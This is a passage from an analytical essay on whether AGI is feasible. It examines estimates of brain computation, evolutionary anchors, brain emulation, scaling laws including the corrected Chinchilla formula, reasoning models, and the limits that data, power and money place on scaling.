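These objections limit the argument from physics but do not refute it. There is currently no good evidence that the brain depends on physics that no computer can imitate. If it does not, some program would make a universal computer behave as intelligently as a person, so AGI is possible in principle. The argument does not show how much computation that program would need, which might be modest or might exceed the capacity of any computer people could ever build. Knowing that the program exists also does not help anyone find it.

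Deutsch is as certain as anyone that AGI is possible, but in 2012, before large language models, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody could program an AGI any better than Turing could have. He thought that a single idea might be missing, and that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. His example shows that someone can be sure AGI is possible while believing that nobody yet knows how to build it.

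Predictions of when AGI will arrive also have to rest on something other than the argument from physics and computation. Turing expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which was too early. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, because he judged that software was the main obstacle and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. If someone had found them the following year, he would have had to change his dates, but not his premises about the brain and the laws of physics.

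## The human brain and evolution as evidence of cost

Even if a program could make a computer as intelligent as a person, it might be too expensive to find or to run. People who think AGI is affordable point to the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists. It runs on about 20 watts, so thirty years of thinking use some 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Natural selection produced the brain without foresight or any goal of producing intelligence, by keeping whatever happened to reproduce well. They argue that if such a process could find so efficient a design, engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to find one too.

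A computer may need far more energy than a brain to do the same work, so the brain's low power use does not directly show how much power a machine would need. Comparing them requires knowing how much computation the brain's work takes.

### How much computation is enough?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can perform. He is a philosopher by training who did the work for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to estimating the bricks for a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out a number of bricks that would surely do, but a cleverer bridge might need far fewer. He tried four methods:

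| Method | What it starts from | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | programs that do the job of the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional | programs that do the job of the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Limit | the brain's 20 watts and the physics of erasing information | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
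| Communication | the traffic between neurons | about 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Simple models of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron take about 1 FLOP per signal, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks this range also covers learning. The brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, may matter a great deal to how people think, but most are too slow or too imprecise to add much computation.

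For the functional method, Carlsmith starts with a network that classifies a photograph using about 10^9 FLOP. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP per second. His middle guess is that the network would need 100 times more computation to be as good as a person, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Multiplying by 100 and dividing by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the result's agreement with the mechanistic range adds only a little confidence.

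The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer that erased bits as ordinary chips do could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second on 20 watts. Carlsmith does not regard this as a strict ceiling, since the brain may not compute that way, but he doubts that matching the brain takes more. He treats the communication method mainly as a suggestion for future work.

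Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much is needed, and one estimate, based on a detailed model of a single neuron, is about 10^21 for the whole brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the full version of Carlsmith's work, adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

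Even so, the hardware is attainable. In 2020 a chip that performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them, for $100,000, would have supplied 10^15. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17. Memory can also be a constraint. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

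### Thirty years of learning

The computation needed to train a system is separate from the computation needed to run it. A learner that works at 10^15 FLOP per second for thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, uses roughly 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives totals of roughly 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and a rate of 10^21 FLOP per second gives roughly 10^30.

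Developers have already used that much computation to train single models. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, puts the figure for Google's PaLM, from 2022, at about 2.5 × 10^24. Training PaLM took more than twice the computation of the thirty-year learner, and developers have trained larger models since.

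But PaLM could not do what a thirty-year-old can do. The main objection to all arguments from hardware is that a computer as powerful as a brain does not come with the brain's algorithm. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made early forecasts of AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power, both recognised this problem. Carlsmith does too, and says that the right software could be extremely or even prohibitively hard to create.

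Training is a partial answer, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. But it takes a lot of computation. One image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP per picture took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Even enough computation does not guarantee that a particular training method will produce a particular ability. The lifetime figure also leaves out the structure a baby's brain already has, which evolution selected over a very long time. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire the equivalent somehow.

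Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this uncertainty in a 2020 draft. She estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI whose impact is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of 2020. That is a different target from AGI, though a related one. Epoch AI summarises her "anchors" as follows:

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
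|---|---|---|
| One human childhood and youth, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| A brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that every anchor is too low. "Feedback" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has improved the system, which might be a second or many years. She called this amount her largest source of uncertainty.

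Her lifetime estimate started at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the plain product above, and Epoch AI does not explain the extra factor. She raised it to 10^28, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The low weight she gave this estimate seems right for methods like those of 2020, since PaLM's training run shows that 10^24 FLOP was not enough. Another method might still succeed with 10^24, because the brain presumably uses one that can, at least with the head start its genes provide.

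### Evolution as a search

Cotra's evolution estimate treats the history of nervous systems as one training run. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her assumptions that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. Over a billion years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP, or 4 × 10^16 times the compute used to train PaLM.

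Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They multiplied 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons each, then multiplied the result by ten to include other animals. They estimated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of those neurons' evolution in one year, depending on how detailed each neuron was. Their simplest neuron model, at 1 FLOP per second per neuron, gives a minimum of about 10^34 rather than 10^31. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP per second. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of progress at that rate would increase the supercomputer's speed about 10^15 times, which would reach only the bottom of the published range.

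Engineers could skip much of the work evolution did. They don't have to reinvent metabolism or immune systems, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection often worked against it because big brains use energy and grow slowly. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

Including the environment could raise the estimate. Evolution took place in the real world and did not have to simulate one, and *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* objects that Cotra's total leaves out the computation a simulation would need. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists proposals that raise the total to 10^45 operations, or to 10^60 if the whole Earth is simulated molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary, because an artificial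 environment built to reward reasoning would probably produce it faster than a faithful copy of a natural one. Their argument is plausible but untested, since no one has evolved a general intelligence in either kind of environment.

So rerunning evolution is not an affordable plan. Shulman and Bostrom fall back on a less direct argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not very hard for evolution.
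3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

Moravec's version of the argument compares AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it. The third premise needs some reason from outside biology to think that engineers search better than natural selection does. The second premise has a flaw, although it looks like common sense.

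### Only the winners can ask

The fact that evolution produced humans doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve. Any intelligent beings that evolved would find that evolution had produced them, whether intelligence appeared on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. Evolution might have needed a vast number of planets to produce intelligence once, far more attempts than engineers have.

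How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Every intelligent being lives where intelligence arose, whether intelligence is common or rare, so its having arisen here is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so she should favour easy evolution by that factor.

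The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the second premise, but the case for AGI would then depend on an assumption with consequences that are hard to accept. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone who accepts it should barely change her mind about how easily intelligence evolves, even if biologists found evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. If she initially gives any positive probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like her, she must also become certain that they exist.

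Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, convergent evolution is one kind of evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Observers must find that every step needed for intelligence happened in their own ancestry, but they need not find that the same steps happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Memory, learning and tool use apparently were not unlikely accidents of the human line, at least after nervous systems had evolved.

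This evidence leaves gaps at the early and late stages of evolution. All these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons, or some obscure feature of that ancestor, may have evolved only by luck. No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence. In slides published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, a hard step separates crows or chimpanzees from people, or the shared ancestor had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. Octopus intelligence might even be a kind that can't develop to the human level, just as chess programs didn't lead to general AI.

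The dates of evolutionary events are also informative. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. When several such steps must happen in order, the chance of finishing n of them by time t is proportional to t^n. On one estimate the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that finish as early as the Earth did is therefore (4.4/5.5)^n, or 0.8^n:

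| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely. Such hard steps also tend to be spread out over the available time, so probably no more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

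The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick takes about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter concludes from the same dates that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts. If it usually evolved quickly, he reasons, we would expect to have appeared much earlier.

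If the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, however, AI researchers can ignore it, because computers need neither. A single hard step between apes and humans would be a problem for them, and the evidence from convergence and timing does not rule one out. The second premise therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that most of the evolution from a worm's nervous system to a crow's was not extraordinarily hard.

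### Copying a brain

Engineers could avoid the search by copying the design that evolution found, as in Chalmers's emulation argument. They would not have to understand the brain's algorithm, but they would have to measure a brain in great detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) divide the job into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring after death from extremely thin slices, and running a model built from both. Like Rapaport, they call the model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs.

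| Animal | Wiring | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons | fully mapped | models with a simulated body reproduce particular behaviours |
| Fruit fly, about 130,000 neurons | several adult brains fully mapped | whole-brain models reproduce the known activity of some circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | several brains imaged, with corrections under way in 2025 | researchers can record nearly the whole brain, but not every spike |
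| Mouse | no whole-brain map | a model of the whole cortex |
| Human | no whole-brain map | runs near full scale, with simplified neurons |

The mouse model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*. Anton Arkhipov, one of its builders, called it a technical milestone, which is a fair description because simulating a cortex is not the same as reproducing a mouse's behavior. More recently, the software vendor MindStudio claimed in *What Is Brain Emulation?* that a company called Eon Systems has run the complete wiring of a fly's brain. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, and running the wiring is much easier than showing that the model behaves like a fly for the same reasons a fly does.

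Data is in the shortest supply. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. Most wiring maps show which neurons connect but not the molecules that help determine how strongly one affects another, and researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which details an emulation can omit. Present models mostly leave out the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons, as well as the brain's many cells that are not neurons.

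Money is also a problem, although mapping is getting cheaper. The first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the roughly 10^11 neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030, which would reduce the cost of a human map to $100 billion, but that would cover only the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. According to a summary of the same report, it is increasingly plausible that faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons will come within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates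 that simulating a human brain is a few decades away.

Emulation is therefore a plausible but slow route to AGI. Its difficulties are only weak evidence against other routes because, as Rapaport argued, a machine can do what a brain does without copying the brain's internal steps.

### Bodies, childhoods and other people

All these estimates assume that the brain does the thinking. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) disputes this. Drawing on anthropology and cognitive science, he argues that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, so a system whose symbols connect only to other symbols lacks something essential. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea of a "collective brain", which holds that an isolated person invents very little and that most of what people can do comes from skills earlier generations worked out and handed down. Bakshi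 concludes that neither a single advance in design nor scaling alone can produce AGI.

If he is right about human development, the thirty-year calculation is incomplete, because it counts one brain's computation but leaves out parents, teachers and several thousand years of accumulated culture. A language model can learn much of that culture from what people have written, without repeating the history that produced it. Text omits some things, such as how hard to grip an egg, but a system that needs such knowledge can have cameras, a robot's arm or a simulated body. Robots are slow and expensive to train with, so embodiment may well raise the cost of AGI for physical work. This matters less for definitions of AGI that cover only mental labour.

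Whether a body is *necessary* for general intelligence is harder to establish. Bakshi tries to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people merely happen to have, which is difficult because, as he admits, human intelligence is the only example available. People who are born blind, or who never have the use of their limbs, still learn to reason abstractly, so no particular sense or limb seems essential. But all of them have had some kind of body, and nearly all have had contact with other people.

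The evidence Bakshi surveys gives his thesis mixed support. GPT-4 models, which never had a body or a childhood, scored at or above human level on most of a set of tests about what other people believe and intend. In another study, language models did much worse when researchers reworded such questions, which suggests that the models were not reasoning as people do. Defenders of embodiment can cite that result, but they also have to explain how a system trained on text scored so well on the first set of tests without the experience they consider indispensable.

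## The argument that learning methods improve with scale

Most builders expect training to find the software that nobody knows how to write by hand, provided they supply enough computation and data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. General learning methods get better as people give them more computation and data.
2. People can keep increasing both.
3. If the methods keep getting better, they will eventually produce systems with the human range of mental abilities.
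4. Therefore people can build AGI with the methods they already have.

This conclusion is much stronger than the argument from physics could support, since it means that AGI is achievable in practice and without a new idea. Greg Brockman of OpenAI stated it without hedging in a 2026 interview, which Kantrowitz published in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman said that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI".

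### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for the first premise in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher with a fixed computer and a few years to work does best by building in expert knowledge, but far more computation soon becomes available, and that knowledge then stops helping or even gets in the way.

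In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency, entrants that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that searched images for edges and cylinders, but later turned to neural networks that learn what to look for.

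These are good examples, but Sutton chose them after the winners were known, and he doesn't count general methods that failed despite having plenty of computation. Unlike running a hospital, chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily practise them millions of times. The winning methods also relied on some human design. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which means applying the same small detector to every part of the picture.

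It is also unclear whether large language models follow his advice. Their training method is very general, but they learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton ended his essay by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". According to R&D World, he has since praised the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for pointing out the limitations of language models, which the magazine describes as a public reversal. However, Sutton recommended search and learning in the 2019 essay and never claimed that learning from human text would be enough, so he could hold both views without contradiction.

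### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computation. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. Researchers report the average over many tokens.

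Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, multiplied the loss by 0.95. The trends held across more than six orders of magnitude, and the network's shape hardly mattered. A company could therefore train small models cheaply and use them to forecast the loss of an expensive one. The team saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

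They also worked out how to divide a given amount of computation between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. They recommended using most of any increase in computation for larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

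Kaplan's group mostly trained very small models and used a single training schedule that made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the group's parameter counts left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. Applying Hoffmann's formula to small models without counting those parameters is enough to roughly reproduce Kaplan's recommendation.

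That formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" will end.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The constants come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake at this step. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on about 240 of the models from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot, and found that the constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. The original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter,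 although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected ones agree with 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10^10 and D is 1.4 × 10^12. The size term comes to 0.081 and the data term to 0.075, so L is 1.974. Now suppose a company has ten times as much computation. Splitting the increase equally means multiplying N and D each by √10, or about 3.16. The size term falls to 0.055 and the data term to 0.049, which gives a loss of 1.921. The table continues the calculation for two more tenfold increases:

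| Training computation (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 3%, and each further one lowers it by less than the one before. But no model can reduce the loss below E, and the first increase eliminates a third of the part that training can remove. Both descriptions are correct, and people who disagree about scaling tend to choose different ones. The same formula explains why Gopher lost. Its size term added only 0.050 to the loss, but its shortage of data added 0.132, which together with E made a total of about 2.00.

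The larger models in the table lie well beyond the data, since Hoffmann's 400 runs included few models with more than 16 billion parameters. The constants also vary with the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to other texts and gets an E of 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for a collection called Cosmopedia. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on one large set of training runs, reduces the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but it is only slightly better at predictions far outside the data. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss falls as a power law. The first premise therefore has a lot of evidence behind it, but no theory guarantees that the pattern will continue.

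### From better prediction to new abilities

The third premise is weaker. The formula predicts the average loss over all kinds of text, and an important ability may hardly affect that average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on doing a piece of long arithmetic correctly, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. In the table above, the first tenfold increase reduced the loss by 0.053, more than 200 times as much. Someone looking only at the average loss could not tell whether the model had acquired the ability.

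Researchers have tried to predict abilities from loss by fitting further formulas. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that in 39% of cases, performance on particular tasks followed a linear trend as the loss fell, after a suitable transformation. In other cases an ability appeared suddenly, or larger models did worse. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely change the trend.

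*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result for builders, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. As long as the training data stay the same, models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. This makes loss a good way to compare models from one family. But the relationship between loss and ability has to be measured, and nobody can measure it for a loss that no model has reached. A builder can use the formula to predict that the next model will have a loss of 1.89, but can only guess whether it will be able to run a company.

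### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant scaling pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Late that year, some observers thought this had stopped working. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* cited reports that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. It also cited Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and longtime believer in scaling, who had told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued.

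OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning models", in September 2024. Developers make such a model by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model as it writes out long chains of reasoning about problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical exercises. The trained model can also use more computation on each question. In a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, researchers who built o1 discuss its ability to backtrack from mistakes and a second kind of scaling law, in which results improve as the model uses more computation to answer a question.

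Extra computation at answer time can help a lot because it lets a model attempt a problem many times. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This only helps if something can recognise the correct solution. The method works well for programs, which can be checked with tests, but is less useful for legal strategies, where recognising the right answer may be as hard as finding it.

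Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 147.1 for o3 in April 2025. Since o1-mini's release, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The gap is large, but the comparison is not controlled, because companies presumably gave their best base models and most of their effort to reasoning.

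Reasoning models support the argument because when progress from one use of computation slowed, builders found two others that still worked. They also weaken it, because someone had to find those uses. If plain pretraining had been enough, the field would not have needed o1, and the next slowdown might also require an idea that nobody has had yet. The new method also depends on reliable scores, and much of the mental work that people do for pay is in fields where answers are harder to check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed extending reinforcement learning to such fields and to longer tasks in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk.

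### OpenAI's figures for its own models

Reasoning models still need a good base. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, o1, o3 and o4-mini all rested on GPT-4o. Outsiders had little idea how much the bases themselves were improving until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and its logarithm is the loss itself. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76 the number of choices is 2.1. OpenAI takes the measurement on its own internal code, which is text that models have not trained on, so the values cannot be compared with those in the earlier table:

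| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a model OpenAI tested on open problems | "groundbreaking" mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | not yet reached | unknown |

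Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes progress on this one number is the main source of surprising new abilities. But he writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these values, and that he does not know what will appear at 0.7. He therefore accepts the gap in the third premise, although he expects abilities to keep appearing.

The published graph also supports part of what the pessimists said in 2024. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The score improved rapidly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so pretraining at OpenAI had stalled for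 a long time but had not reached its limit.

Some of the flat stretch might be an artifact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and a better model can have the same loss per token as a worse one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokens, so that comparison is fair. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he warned that scores from different companies are generally not directly comparable. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

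The score also does not separate the effects of scale from those of better methods. OpenAI attributes the rapid gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in computation, without saying how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from new algorithms, the graph is evidence that researchers can keep improving language models, but only weak evidence that they could have done so by making the old ones larger. The score also does not measure reasoning at answer time, which, as Pachocki points out, has greatly increased what models can do.

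### Data, power, chips and money

The second premise is that people can keep increasing computation and data. The supply of text is an obvious limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text written by people, and expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 46,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla.

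Developers can partly get around this limit by using images, sound and video, repeating the best text, or training on text that models have produced. Reinforcement learning creates its own data, because the model learns from its own attempts. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better text reduces the number of tokens a model of a given size needs. The corrected formula also suggests that running out of text would matter surprisingly little for the loss. With 300 trillion tokens the data term is only about 0.01, so more text of the same kind could reduce the loss by at most that much. Either that small reduction would bring a great deal of what people mean by intelligence, or further progress will have to come from something other than predicting more text. OpenAI takes the first view. It expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the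 lowest possible loss, though nobody knows what that loss is.

The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure with roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI hoped to reduce the cost per gigawatt to about $20 billion over five years and eventually to add a gigawatt every week. It was also exploring new chip factories.

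Thirty gigawatts would run about 21 million chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, together they would do about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. These figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and newer chips would do more. The total is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. A model trained optimally with that much compute would need about 500 trillion tokens, more than Villalobos's whole estimated stock. Its loss would be 1.84 by the formula, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla.

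No company would use all its computation for one training run, because customers need some too. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems, and it had shut down video generation partly for this reason. There seems to be room, then, for a few more tenfold increases in computation but not for ten, since each costs about ten times as much as the last unless chips or algorithms improve. Builders who expect scaling to reach AGI are betting that it will do so before the money runs out, or that the systems will earn enough to pay for the next increase.

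### What the critics think scaling lacks

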